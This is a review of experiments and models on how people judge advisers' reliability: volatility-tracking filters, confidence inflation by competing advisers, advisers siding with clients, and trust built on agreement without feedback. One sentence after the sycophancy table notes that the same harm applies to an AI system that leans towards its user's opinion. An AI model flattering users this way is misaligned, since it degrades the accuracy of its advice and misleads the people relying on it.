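The lowest level is whether the current piece of advice is accurate, coded as 1 or 0. The middle level is the adviser's current tendency to give accurate advice. The model expresses this tendency in log-odds, an unbounded scale where 0 means even odds, 1.4 means an 80% chance of accurate advice and −1.4 means a 20% chance. The top level is the volatility of that tendency. The model assumes that the middle and top levels both drift in random steps with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the top level controls the size of the middle level's steps.

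Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, write out the equations for each update. The one for the middle level looks much like the prediction-error rule:

new log-odds = old log-odds + uncertainty × (outcome − predicted probability)

The uncertainty is the variance of the learner's belief about the adviser's tendency, and it does the job of a learning rate. The learner recalculates it on every trial:

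1 / new uncertainty = 1 / (old uncertainty + expected drift) + *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the advice is right, and the expected drift is the variance of the possible change in the adviser's tendency since the last trial. The expected drift depends on the estimated volatility.

Two hypothetical learners both start at even odds with an uncertainty of 0.20, and both see the adviser get one answer right. They differ only in how changeable they think the adviser is.

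| | Adviser seems steady | Adviser seems changeable |
|---|---|---|
| Expected drift | 0.01 | 1.13 |
| New uncertainty | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Prediction error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New log-odds | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| New probability that the adviser is right | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The same evidence moves the second learner's belief about five times as far. A learner then compares how far their middle-level belief moved with how far they expected it to move. If an adviser they trusted is suddenly wrong several times in a row, the belief moves further than expected, so they raise their estimate of volatility and learn faster from the next few outcomes.

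This filter is similar in approach to the volatility-tracking model that Behrens and colleagues built in 2007. The main practical difference is that the filter has adjustable parameters, so researchers can fit it to each person. One parameter sets how strongly the volatility estimate affects learning about the adviser. Another sets a basic learning speed that does not depend on volatility, and a third sets how quickly volatility can change.

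The researchers describe the middle level as the adviser's intention or "fidelity", but mathematically it is just the adviser's current reliability. Charlton and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has no separate quantity for trustworthiness. The third level adds a way to detect that an adviser has changed, which matters for the last adviser in the first table, but it does not identify a motive.

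### What volatility did to choices

Diaconescu and colleagues compared 12 models of the players. In some models, players learned about the adviser with all three levels. Others left out changing volatility or used a prediction-error rule with a fixed learning rate. The models also differed in whether players used the advice, the pie chart or both, and in whether volatility affected the choice itself.

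The winning model had all three levels, used both sources and let volatility affect choices. The researchers estimated a probability of 0.78 that it was the right model for a randomly chosen player, and no other model reached 0.05. Its estimates also matched what players said when asked at eight points in the game whether the adviser was helpful, misleading or uninformative, while estimates from the fixed-rate rule did not. The evidence is good for a sample of 16, but the sample is too small to show how common other ways of learning are.

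In the winning model, volatility affects players twice. It speeds up their learning, and it also makes their choices less consistent with what they believe. If *b* is the player's overall belief that the advised colour will win, the model gives

probability of following the advice = *b*^β / (*b*^β + (1 − *b*)^β)

The exponent β falls as the adviser seems more volatile. Someone who gives the advised colour a 70% chance would follow the advice 93% of the time if β is 3, but only 70% of the time if β is 1.

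Diaconescu and colleagues describe the less consistent choices as exploratory. But exploring had no benefit in this game, because the player saw the winning colour whichever one he picked. The sensible response to an unpredictable adviser is to move *b* towards what the pie chart shows and then act on it. Players probably lost points by choosing less consistently.

### The blindfolded adviser

Each pair also played a version in which the adviser's intentions could not affect his advice, because he wore a blindfold and drew each card from one of six decks. Some decks were right 80% of the time and others 20%. The player could see which deck each card came from and knew that the decks differed in accuracy, but not by how much.

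Players predicted 64% of outcomes correctly in this version, compared with 73% in the main game. They also gave the advice less weight, 0.28 compared with 0.39 on a scale from 0 (using only the pie chart) to 1 (using only the advice). The researchers conclude that people perform better and rely more on advice when someone gives it intentionally.

The comparison may instead show that people are poor at exploiting advice that is reliably wrong, at least from several sources at once, and may be only weak evidence about intentions. In the main game the advice was right about three-quarters of the time, so a player who simply followed it did well. In the blindfolded version, simply following the cards would have been no better than guessing if there were as many bad decks as good ones. Players had to learn six decks separately and reverse the advice from the bad ones. Doing so would have made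 them right 80% of the time, compared with 65% if they ignored the cards. They were actually right 64% of the time, which suggests that they got almost nothing out of the cards.

The three-level models also did best in the blindfolded version, but it was no longer clear whether volatility affected choices, because models with and without that effect did about equally well (0.32 and 0.35). People learn about volatility for decks of cards too, so this learning is not a sign that they are thinking about an adviser's motives.

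### Weighing advice against one's own experience

In the 2014 game, the player could read the odds off a pie chart. The later brain-imaging experiment *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* removed the chart, so participants had to learn the odds from past cards while also learning about the adviser. The researchers analysed data from 38 people, who each did 160 trials. The advice came from video clips of advisers in the earlier face-to-face game, and was right on 56% of trials. After each prediction, participants bet one to ten points on it.

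The researchers used the word arbitration for how people divide their reliance between the two sources. In their model, this depends on the precision of each prediction, which is the inverse of its variance:

weight on advice = precision of advice / (precision of advice + precision of own experience)

If the prediction from advice has a precision of 3 and the prediction from past cards has a precision of 1, the advice gets three-quarters of the weight. An extra parameter represents a person's tendency to favour the advice or the cards regardless of precision.

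The most probable of the nine models, at 0.63, had three levels for each source and weighted the sources in this way. A model with the same weighting but without changing volatility came second, at 0.15. A version that assumed everyone learned as an ideal Bayesian would, much as the model of Behrens and colleagues does, had a probability of 0.03. Participants bet more when the model gave more weight to the advice, and less when the adviser seemed volatile.

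They also gave the advice more weight than its precision justified. In both the 2014 game and Charlton and colleagues' experiment, people who had a pie chart gave it more weight than they gave the advice. People may trust an adviser more than their own rough impressions and trust stated odds more than either, although the parameters in these models are not directly comparable.

In the published reviews of *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, one reviewer thought that the bets might simply reflect confidence. Participants made one bet per trial, not one for each source, so it is hard to know which source a large bet was based on. The researchers replied that the bets do measure confidence, and that arbitration is inferred from the model. That is a fair answer, but it means that the evidence for arbitration depends on how good the model is.

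Two reviewers also questioned whether the advice was social at all, because it was recorded and was not compared with a non-social source. The researchers replied that 30 of the 38 participants thought the adviser had deliberately used a strategy, and that the results were the same when they analysed only those 30. They also argued that participants must have been thinking about intentions because models without volatility fitted badly. The second argument fails because such models had also fitted badly when the adviser wore a blindfold.

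The brain results have the same limitation. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the midbrain rose when the model favoured participants' own experience, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala rose when it favoured the advice. Without a control, these results could reflect the difference between people and cards, or between video clips and remembered outcomes.

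### Which errors come first

If the brain updates its estimates roughly as the filter does, it should compute the error about the advice before the error about volatility, because the second depends on the first. fMRI is too slow to test this, so Charlton and colleagues used EEG, which tracks electrical activity millisecond by millisecond. They published the results in January 2026.

The 43 volunteers each did 170 trials with a pie chart and recorded advice. The adviser was mostly helpful for the first 34 trials, switched repeatedly between helping and misleading for the next 102, and was helpful again for the last 34. The table shows when, after each result, brain activity varied with quantities from the model.

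| Quantity | When it affected the EEG signal | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Error about the pie chart | 418–473 ms | 441 ms |
| Error about the advice | 352–550 ms | 445 ms |
| Error about the combined prediction | 426–550 ms | 535 ms |
| Error about volatility | 500–550 ms | 535 ms |
| Precision of the volatility belief | 320–332 ms | Not reported |

The errors appeared in the predicted order. The precision of the volatility belief, in the last row, was predicted to come last but came first. Charlton and colleagues suggest that the brain may compute precision in parallel with errors or by some other method. They found no overall effect for the precision of the belief about the advice.

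The order of the errors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an effect enters the table only when it passes a statistical threshold, and a weak effect passes it later than a strong one that began at the same time. The analysis stopped at 550 milliseconds, so the volatility error may have peaked later.

The researchers also could not fully separate volatility from noise. They replayed real people's advice, which was more erratic in the middle phase in ways that went beyond changes of side. Some of the responses that the model attributes to a changing adviser may therefore be responses to an inconsistent one.

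The best model let each person's estimate of volatility drift towards a level of their own, and on average these estimates drifted upwards. EEG responses in the last 34 trials did not differ detectably from those in the volatile phase, although the adviser had become helpful again. This fits the idea that people stay wary for a while after an adviser has misled them. Participants knew that wrong advice could be an honest mistake or deliberate, but the experiment did not record which they assumed.

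### Advisers who compete for influence

In all these models, the listener tries to predict the adviser. Real advisers also watch their listeners and adjust to them. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) had participants act as advisers competing with a rival.

A client was looking for a coin in either a black or a white urn. At the start of each trial, the client chose one of two advisers to follow. Both advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The proportion of black squares was the probability that the coin was in the black urn. Each adviser named an urn and stated a confidence from 1 to 5, which everyone could see before the client's urn was opened. An adviser who only reported the evidence would match confidence to the grid.

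In three of the four groups (58 people online, 29 in a laboratory and 32 in a scanner), computer programs played the rival and the client. The client program scored every piece of advice from 1, for being fully confident and wrong, to 10, for being fully confident and right. It then divided ten points of influence between the advisers:

new influence = 10 × own influence × own score² / (own influence × own score² + rival's influence × rival's score²)

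With a client like this, an adviser who is being ignored should exaggerate their confidence. Suppose the ignored adviser has 2 points of influence and the rival has 8, and the rival picks the wrong urn with a confidence of 3, which scores 3. If the ignored adviser picks the right urn with the lowest confidence, which scores 6, each adviser ends up with 5 points. With the highest confidence, the ignored adviser gets 7.4 points and overtakes the rival. A wrong pick does the ignored adviser little harm, since the client was not listening to them.

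The adviser in the lead should be cautious. If the leader is wrong and the rival is right with a confidence of 3, the leader will have 6.1 points and stay ahead after stating the lowest confidence, but will have only 0.6 points after stating the highest.

Participants generally overstated their confidence, and did so more when the client was ignoring them. They exaggerated most when they had been doing better than their rival but the client still chose the rival. In the fourth group, real people played all three roles in 16 trios, and the advisers again exaggerated most in that situation. Participants in the laboratory and the scanner behaved this way even though they earned nothing extra for being chosen.

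The adjustment was small compared with the constant overstatement. In the fitted model, the effect of being chosen was −0.07, while the general bias was 0.67. About a third of participants instead became more confident when chosen, which Hertz and colleagues call a defensive strategy. This strategy was somewhat more common among people who fear being judged badly, but that trait explained only about 6% of the variation.

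How certain an adviser sounds depends partly on whether the adviser feels overlooked, so a listener who has stopped following someone should expect that person to sound surer on the same evidence. The listener can compare an adviser's stated confidence with how often that adviser has been right at that level of confidence, but has to keep checking, because the match can change with the relationship. Ignoring confidence altogether would be a mistake, because the grid influenced what advisers said, and the advisers who exaggerated most were often those with the better recent record.

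### Advisers who side with their clients

Advisers can also win favour by agreeing. *Do we advise as one likes?* tested this in four studies with 346 students, who advised a client on whether the real price of a property was higher or lower than the price on the screen. The client was in fact a computer program. The students first gave advice on 66 properties without seeing the client's opinion. They then saw the same properties again, mostly with the client's opinion, which the researchers had set to contradict the student's first answer half the time.

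Advisers shifted their answers towards the client's, even in the second study, where they earned money for accurate advice and so had no direct financial benefit from agreeing. Their odds of changing an answer were higher when the client disagreed with them than when the client agreed, by a factor of about 6.4 on properties where the client was right and about 2.3 on properties where the client was wrong.

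Advisers may side with a client who is wrong because they want to please the client or because they treat the client's opinion as evidence. The students might reasonably have done the latter, since they knew little about property and could not see who was right. In a third round of the same study, participants advised on the same properties again without seeing any opinions, either for the same client or for a new one. Those with a new client were less likely to keep the answers they had changed (the odds were about 39% lower). A new client should have made no difference if they had changed their minds because of the evidence.

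The evidence that advisers learn this habit from having their advice accepted is weaker. In the third study, the client switched between preferring agreement and preferring disagreement, accepting 70% of the preferred kind of advice and 30% of the other. Of 111 advisers, 67 agreed less often when the client preferred disagreement, and the average shift was significant but small. In the fourth study, the client accepted advice less often overall, and only 42 of 100 advisers shifted in that direction. The researchers still conclude that advisers learned in both studies, because reinforcement-learning models fitted best. In the fourth study, though, the best model fitted only slightly better than one in which advisers lean towards the client by a constant amount and learn nothing.

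In the winning model, advisers learn a lot when a client accepts advice that matches the client's own view, and little when the client rejects such advice. If that is right, a client who wants to be contradicted would find it hard to teach an adviser to disagree.

We can calculate how much this harms the client. Suppose that, working alone, a client is right 60% of the time and an adviser 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The adviser then starts giving in on half of their disagreements, chosen at random.

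| | Adviser gives own opinion | Adviser gives in half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 70% | 65% |
| Advice agrees with client | 54% | 77% |
| Client correct when adviser agrees | 78% | 66% |
| Adviser correct when adviser disagrees | 61% | 61% |
| Rating by a learner who weighs agreement and results equally | 62% | 71% |

The adviser's rating goes up even though the adviser gets worse. The last row uses the sequential model from Boorman and colleagues' betting task. The same calculation applies to an AI system that leans towards its user's opinion.

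Agreement becomes less informative. An adviser's "yes" used to raise the client's chance of being right from 60% to 78%, and now raises it only to 66%. A "no" is as informative as before, but the client hears it half as often. The simplest remedy is for clients to hear the advice before sharing their own opinion.

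## Learning about advisers without feedback

Clients who hear the advice before sharing their own opinion still have to judge how good the adviser is, often without ever learning the correct answer. In Boorman and colleagues' betting task, agreement between client and adviser added no information once the result appeared. When no result appears, agreement may be the only evidence of the adviser's quality, and under some conditions it is good evidence.

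### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose a judge and an adviser choose between the same two options, and their errors are independent, as in the betting task. If the judge is right with probability *p* and the adviser with probability *a*, the earlier formula for agreement becomes

rate of agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

| Judge's own accuracy | Agreement with an 80% adviser | Agreement with a 60% adviser | Gap |
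|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| 90% | 74% | 58% | 16 points |

The gap in agreement is 2*p* − 1 times the gap in accuracy. A judge who is guessing (*p* = 0.5) agrees with every adviser half the time and so learns nothing about any of them.

Judges who know their own accuracy can work backwards:

adviser's accuracy = (rate of agreement − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

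If a judge is right 70% of the time, agreeing with an adviser 62% of the time implies that the adviser is right 80% of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that a judge who instead treats the rate of agreement as the adviser's accuracy will rate good advisers too low. The judge will still rank the advisers in the right order.

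Learning this way is slow. A judge who is right 70% of the time needs seven or eight times as many trials to tell these two advisers apart by counting agreements as by seeing the results.

### Why confidence should matter

A judge's 70% accuracy is usually an average over easier and harder questions. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on half the questions, guesses on the other half, and can tell which are which. The two advisers' rates of agreement with the judge then differ only on the first half, by 16 points. Agreement on the guesses only adds noise, so a judge who ignores it can tell the advisers apart with about half as many trials.

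Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do something like this, and call it the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. In their model, the learner gives the adviser credit on each trial equal to the estimated chance that the advice was right:

credit = confidence, if the adviser agrees

credit = 1 − confidence, if the adviser disagrees

The learner's estimate of the adviser is the average credit the adviser has received so far. A learner who is 90% sure of an answer gives 0.9 credit if the adviser agrees and 0.1 if the adviser disagrees. A learner who is guessing gives 0.5 either way.

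Pescetelli and Yeung say that confidence makes assessments of advisers more accurate. It does help people tell advisers apart, but it does not improve their estimates of how accurate each adviser is. In the example, the 80% adviser would earn an average credit of about 0.60 and the 60% adviser about 0.53. Both are even further from the advisers' true accuracy than the plain rates of agreement, 0.62 and 0.54.

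### Learning from independent advisers

In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, 46 people did 500 trials of the dots task, again with about 71% of their first answers correct. Four advisers, each with a woman's photograph and a recorded voice, gave advice 100 times each. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. One adviser in each pair was well calibrated, in that she was always right when she said "I'm sure". The other sounded equally sure whether she was right or wrong.

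Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others got no feedback on individual trials, though everyone saw an overall score after each block.

The researchers measured trust in two ways. Every two blocks, participants rated each adviser's accuracy, confidence, trustworthiness and influence, and the researchers combined these ratings into one competence score. They also measured influence as the average change in a participant's confidence after the adviser agreed minus the average change after she disagreed. If a participant's confidence rises by one step on average after agreement and falls by two after disagreement, the adviser's influence is 3.

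Accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones, and calibrated advisers more than uncalibrated ones. Participants also rated the accurate and calibrated advisers as more competent. The effects of accuracy and calibration did not differ detectably between the groups with and without feedback. In the group without feedback, both effects on influence were significant, but the effects on ratings just missed significance (p = 0.07 for accuracy and 0.05 for calibration). With only 23 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of feedback.

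The experiment is fairly good evidence that people can learn about advisers without feedback. It does not show whether they weigh agreement by confidence, because a learner who counted agreements would have ranked the advisers the same way.

### When errors are shared

A judge and an adviser who tend to make the same errors will agree more often than the formula predicts. The follower and the forecaster, for example, may have read the same newspaper. A judge who assumes their errors are independent will mistake the extra agreement for accuracy.

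If a judge is right 70% of the time, a perfect independent adviser would agree with the judge 70% of the time. An adviser who is no better than the judge can also agree that often, and would then look perfect. An adviser who just repeats the judge's opinion agrees every time but is right only 70% of the time.

Even a small overlap matters. If *k* is the covariance between the judge being right and the adviser being right, the formula becomes

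rate of agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) + 2*k*

A judge who infers the adviser's accuracy from how often they agree, without allowing for *k*, overestimates it by 2*k*/(2*p* − 1), which is 5*k* when *p* is 0.7. Suppose the adviser is also right 70% of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.19. Then *k* is 0.04, they agree 66% of the time, and the judge estimates that the adviser is right 90% of the time.

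This can happen without any copying or common source. If the judge and the adviser are each right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each, they also agree 66% of the time. A judge whose confidence shows which questions are easy can apply the formula to those alone and will get 90%, the adviser's true accuracy on them. But confidence doesn't help with a shared misconception, because the judge feels sure of that answer too.

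Overconfidence strengthens a judge's preference for advisers who agree with them over advisers who are accurate. Suppose a judge feels 95% sure about a topic but is right only 60% of the time. An adviser who shares all the judge's opinions earns an average credit of 0.95, while one who is always right earns 0.59. If the judge had felt only 60% sure, the credits would have been 0.60 and 0.52. The judge prefers the less accurate adviser in both cases, but overconfidence widens the gap from 0.08 to 0.36.

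In their second experiment, with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy by controlling how often each adviser agreed with participants' right and wrong first answers.

| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong | Overall agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 93% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 79% | 17% | 60% | 80% |
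| Inaccurate, often agrees | 79% | 83% | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 64% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Without feedback, participants rated advisers who often agreed as more competent, and agreement accounted for about 18% of the variation in ratings. The advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect. With feedback, accuracy accounted for about 20% of the variation and agreement for 6%. Participants therefore rated advisers somewhat higher for agreeing even when they could see who was right, as in the betting task.

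Participants were also influenced more by advisers who usually agreed with them, even on trials where those advisers disagreed. This suggests that participants had formed a lasting opinion of each adviser and were not just dismissing unwelcome advice.

Accurate advisers also seemed to have slightly more influence in the group without feedback. The confidence rule predicts this, because people tend to be surer when they are right, and accurate advisers agreed with more of their correct answers. But the evidence is borderline, because the reported F of 4.09 is slightly below the usual significance threshold for a group of 23.

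### Testing the role of confidence

The third experiment tested confidence more directly, using data from 48 people. Each of its three advisers was right about 70% of the time and agreed with participants about 58% of the time. They differed only in which correct answers they agreed with. The "bias-sharing" adviser agreed with 80% of the participant's most confident correct answers and 60% of the least confident ones. The "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and the "unbiased" adviser agreed with 70% at every level. All three agreed with 30% of wrong answers.

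With feedback, participants rated the anti-bias adviser above the bias-sharing one. The two were equally accurate, but the higher rating makes sense because the anti-bias adviser was more useful when participants were unsure. If someone is 55% sure of an answer, disagreement from the anti-bias adviser lowers their chance of being right to 26%, compared with 41% for the bias-sharing adviser.

Without feedback, the bias-sharing adviser got the highest ratings and had the most influence, as Pescetelli and Yeung had predicted. However, participants rated this adviser significantly above only the unbiased one, not the anti-bias one (p = 0.07, one-sided). When the researchers applied the confidence rule to the trials that participants had actually seen, it instead put both the bias-sharing and the unbiased adviser clearly above the anti-bias one, with no reliable difference between those two.

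Across the three experiments, the confidence rule predicted participants' final confidence better than plain agreement did (p = 0.009), but the difference was very small.

*Psychology of advisor choice* tested for the same effect in people's choice of adviser in two later studies. In the first, a laboratory study, 24 people chose the bias-sharing adviser over the anti-bias one 55% of the time, not significantly different from chance, and the two advisers had about the same influence. The second, an online study with 50 participants, used a stronger contrast. One adviser agreed with 90% of participants' confident correct answers and the other with 50%, but participants chose the bias-sharing adviser only 47% of the time. Jaquiery concludes that confidence-weighted agreement is unlikely to be the main source of trust in advisers. There is much stronger evidence that people trust advisers more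 for agreeing with them than that they weigh this agreement by confidence.

### Choosing an adviser by agreement

People often decide whom to ask for advice as well as how much to follow it. Matt Jaquiery and Nick Yeung studied the choice of adviser in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, using data from 360 people. Participants spent one block of trials with each of two advisers, then chose between them on every trial. Some did the dots task, with 60 trials per adviser before the choice. Others judged when historical events happened, with at most 15 questions per adviser.

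The table shows how often participants chose the adviser named first. The figures in the last row come from Jaquiery's thesis.

| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| More accurate over more agreeing | 54% | 49% | 81% |

The figures of 57%, 61%, 63%, 67% and 81% differ significantly from an even split.

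The agreement formula helps explain why people without feedback could pick out the accurate adviser in the dots task but not in the dates task. In the dots task, the better adviser agreed with participants about five more times in 60 trials. In the dates task, participants were right only 59% of the time, so the expected difference in agreement was about half a question in 15, which is too small for anyone to detect reliably.

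The researchers had expected people without feedback to choose the agreeing adviser, but on average these participants had no preference (last row). In the dots task, about half the participants clearly favoured one adviser, but they split fairly evenly between the two.

Jaquiery suggests that participants may have used confidence to detect the accurate adviser, though the data did not support this. The credit rule cannot produce that result, because the agreeing adviser should have earned more credit. In the dots task, the agreeing adviser agreed 80% of the time whether participants were right or wrong, while the accurate one agreed with 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The agreeing adviser therefore agreed at least as often at every level of confidence. A better explanation may be that some people notice when an adviser is repeating their own answer. Several participants in the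 dates task said afterwards that the agreeing adviser tended to do this.

The preferences in the dots task were also weak compared with participants' preference for the adviser at the top of the screen, whom they chose 65% of the time in the experiment on accuracy. The researchers had balanced the positions in that experiment, but in the dates task each type of adviser always appeared in the same place, so position may explain part of the 63% preference for agreement. It cannot easily explain the large effects of feedback, since both groups saw the same layout.

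People also decide whether to ask for advice. *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung, 2021) found that confidence guided people's search for advice much as it should according to probability theory. Once people had the advice, they tended to either accept it outright or ignore it, and they differed a lot in which they did.

People ask for advice less when they are confident. This is sensible for the decision at hand, but it makes advisers harder to evaluate, because agreement is most informative about an adviser when the person asking is already sure of the answer. People who ask only when they have no idea will learn almost nothing about whom to ask next time. They would learn more by also asking some questions whose answers they already know.

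### How like-minded clusters form

Suppose people sort ambiguous cases into A and B, which are equally common. One group says A 80% of the time whatever the truth is, and the other says B 80% of the time. Everyone is right half the time, so everyone deserves equal trust. But two members of the same group agree on 68% of cases, while members of different groups agree on 32%. People who judge each other by agreement will come to trust their own group more.

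Pescetelli and Yeung simulated a less extreme version of this. Their agents had initial leanings towards A or B but also saw noisy evidence. At each step, an agent made a judgement, heard another agent's opinion, revised its own, and updated its trust in the other agent using the prediction-error rule with a learning rate of 0.1. Without feedback, the agents used confidence-weighted agreement instead of the correct answer.

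Agents came to place more trust in those who shared their leaning than in those who did not, although both groups were equally accurate. This clustering of trust was strongest when feedback was rare and the evidence was weak. Random noise in the agents' perception reduced the clustering because it made their judgements depend less on their shared leanings.

After 500 steps, the researchers let the leanings change with experience. The leanings soon faded when agents picked partners at random, even without feedback, but they persisted and sometimes grew when agents picked partners they trusted and feedback was scarce. Agents asked like-minded agents more often, became surer of their shared view, and then had even more reason to prefer each other. In this model, trusting like-minded agents does not sustain clusters unless agents also choose whom to hear.

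The experiments on choice give the theory only partial support. Without feedback, people preferred advisers who agreed with them when the advisers were equally accurate, but not when the adviser who agreed more often was less accurate. People also varied far more than the simulated agents, which all followed the same rule. None of the experiments let people advise each other over time, so they did not test whether clusters form.

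Evidence from outside these tasks is also mixed. In an experiment reported on a conference poster (Naborn, 2023), 203 people chose whom to ask about a new ballot measure. They strongly preferred an adviser who weakly agreed with their politics to one who strongly disagreed, although someone who reliably disagrees is also informative. Jaquiery and Yeung reviewed earlier research, mostly on political media, and found moderate evidence that people seek out sources they agree with but poor evidence that they avoid sources they disagree with. Both kinds of evidence are weaker in more realistic tasks.

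### When agreement is a fair test

Pescetelli and Yeung argue that favouring people who agree with us, which psychologists usually treat as a bias, may be a by-product of a sensible strategy. The mathematics supports this argument when advisers are independent and the judge is right more than half the time on questions with two options. On topics where the judge is usually wrong, worse advisers agree with the judge more often.

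Full independence is not necessary for ranking two advisers. Suppose their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, with the first higher, and their errors overlap with the judge's by *k*₁ and *k*₂. If both answer the same kinds of question, then over enough trials the better adviser will agree more often exactly when

(2*p* − 1)(*a*₁ − *a*₂) > 2(*k*₂ − *k*₁)

If the overlaps are equal, the right side is zero and any judge with *p* above 0.5 gets the order right. For a judge who is right 70% of the time and advisers who are right 80% and 60% of the time, the order is correct as long as *k*₂ exceeds *k*₁ by less than 0.04.

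To estimate an adviser's actual accuracy from agreement, judges have to know their own accuracy and rule out or correct for any overlap. Weighting agreement by confidence helps only if judges are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

Agreement is more informative when there are more than two options, because people who are independently wrong are less likely to pick the same wrong answer. With four options and equally tempting wrong answers, a judge who is right 70% of the time would agree with the 80% adviser 12 percentage points more often than with the 60% adviser, compared with 8 points when there are two options.

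Judges who know roughly how often they are right can make a simple check for independence. With two options, an independent adviser cannot, in the long run, agree with a judge who is right more than half the time more often than that judge is right. Two of the advisers in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment failed this check, since they agreed 80% of the time with people who were right about 70% of the time. Passing is only weak evidence of independence, because the 70% accurate adviser whose errors correlate at 0.19 with the judge's agrees just 66% of the time and would pass.

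## Turning a belief about reliability into a decision

People can know exactly how reliable an adviser is and still use the advice badly. They have to weigh the adviser's reliability against that of their own opinion, and they often get this wrong even when told how reliable each is.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

For numerical estimates, researchers measure reliance with the weight of advice:

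weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives the example of someone who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and hears an adviser say 1830. If the person then answers 1890, they have moved 15 of the 75 years towards the advice, which means they gave it a weight of 0.2. The weight ranges from 0, for ignoring the advice, to 1, for adopting it. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have produced the correct answer.

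Weight of advice is undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate, and it is hard to interpret when the final estimate falls outside the range between the two. It also does not measure confidence. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (2021) distinguishes changing a best guess from changing the probabilities attached to all the possible answers. Two people given the same advice could both move from 1905 to 1870, and so have the same weight of advice, even if one became much surer than the other.

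### How much weight advice deserves

If two people's errors are independent and neither person consistently guesses too high or too low, each estimate should get weight in proportion to its precision, as in the arbitration model described earlier. Two equally precise estimates should each get a weight of 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, the adviser's precision is four times as high, so the advice should get a weight of 0.8.

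Giving advice somewhat too much or too little weight makes the final estimate only slightly less accurate. Averaging two equally good, independent estimates reduces the typical error by 29%, and a weight of only 0.27 on the advice still reduces it by 22%. Shared errors matter more, because if the two people's errors correlate at 0.5, even the best weight reduces the typical error by only 13%.

With a yes-or-no question, the judge cannot settle on a point in between. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent, the best method is to convert each person's reliability *p* into log-odds and add them:

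log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Each opinion is weighted by the log odds that the person giving it is right, with "yes" counted as positive and "no" as negative. A judge who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39. If they agree, their weights add up to 1.79, and the probability that they are right is 0.86. If they disagree, the difference is 0.98 in the adviser's favor, and the probability that the adviser is right is 0.73.

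Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 questions, on average, the adviser will be right and the judge wrong on 32, and the reverse will be true on 12. The adviser is therefore right in 32 of the 44 disagreements.

The judge should therefore follow the adviser whenever they disagree, and will then be right 80% of the time. A judge who follows the adviser in a random half of the disagreements will be right only 70% of the time, so discounting advice can reduce accuracy much more in yes-or-no decisions than in numerical estimates. But misjudging the adviser may not reduce accuracy at all. A judge who thinks this adviser is right only 65% of the time will still follow the advice every time, if they know that they themselves are right 60% of the time.

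The judge's own opinion becomes useful when its accuracy varies between questions. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on a quarter of the questions, guesses on the rest, and can tell which are which. This judge is still right 60% of the time overall. If they kept their own answers on the first quarter and followed the adviser on the rest, they would be right 82.5% of the time, slightly more often than the adviser alone.

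### Why people discount advice

People usually give advice less weight than it deserves. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured the weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Participants discounted advice relative to their own opinions. Yaniv later wrote that they gave good advice more weight than poor advice but discounted both.

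Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers acquire a reputation quickly, and that people revise it asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Ordinary learning could produce part of this pattern. If a learner's belief about an adviser is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80, one mistake lowers the mean to 0.73, while one success raises it only to 0.82. But the same learner would raise a bad adviser from 0.20 to 0.27 after one success, so a bad reputation would be as easy to repair as a good one is to lose. The asymmetry is therefore a bias only if people regain trust in a bad adviser more slowly than this learner would.

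Yaniv's 2004 paper shows more clearly how large the discount is. In the first study, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, then saw another student's estimate for each and answered again. They earned a bonus for accuracy but never saw the correct dates. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, with average errors of 50 and 56 years. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, but the best weight, which Yaniv calculated from the true dates, was 0.44.

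Even so, the advice reduced participants' average error by 20%, to 45 years. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the error by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant. This fits the calculation above, in which even a low weight gives most of the benefit.

The weight people gave to advice averaged 0.27, but it was about 0.3 or less on 58% of trials and 0.7 or more on 22%. The average therefore does not mean that people usually move about a quarter of the way toward the advice. *Seeking advice* similarly notes that people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases.

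The weight participants gave to advice also depended on how much they knew. The more accurate half of the students gave it a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33. In a second study, with 48 people, the more accurate half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimates and only 0.17 to distant advice. Someone whose estimates are usually close to the truth has some reason to doubt an adviser who strongly disagrees. The less accurate half showed no clear decline with distance.

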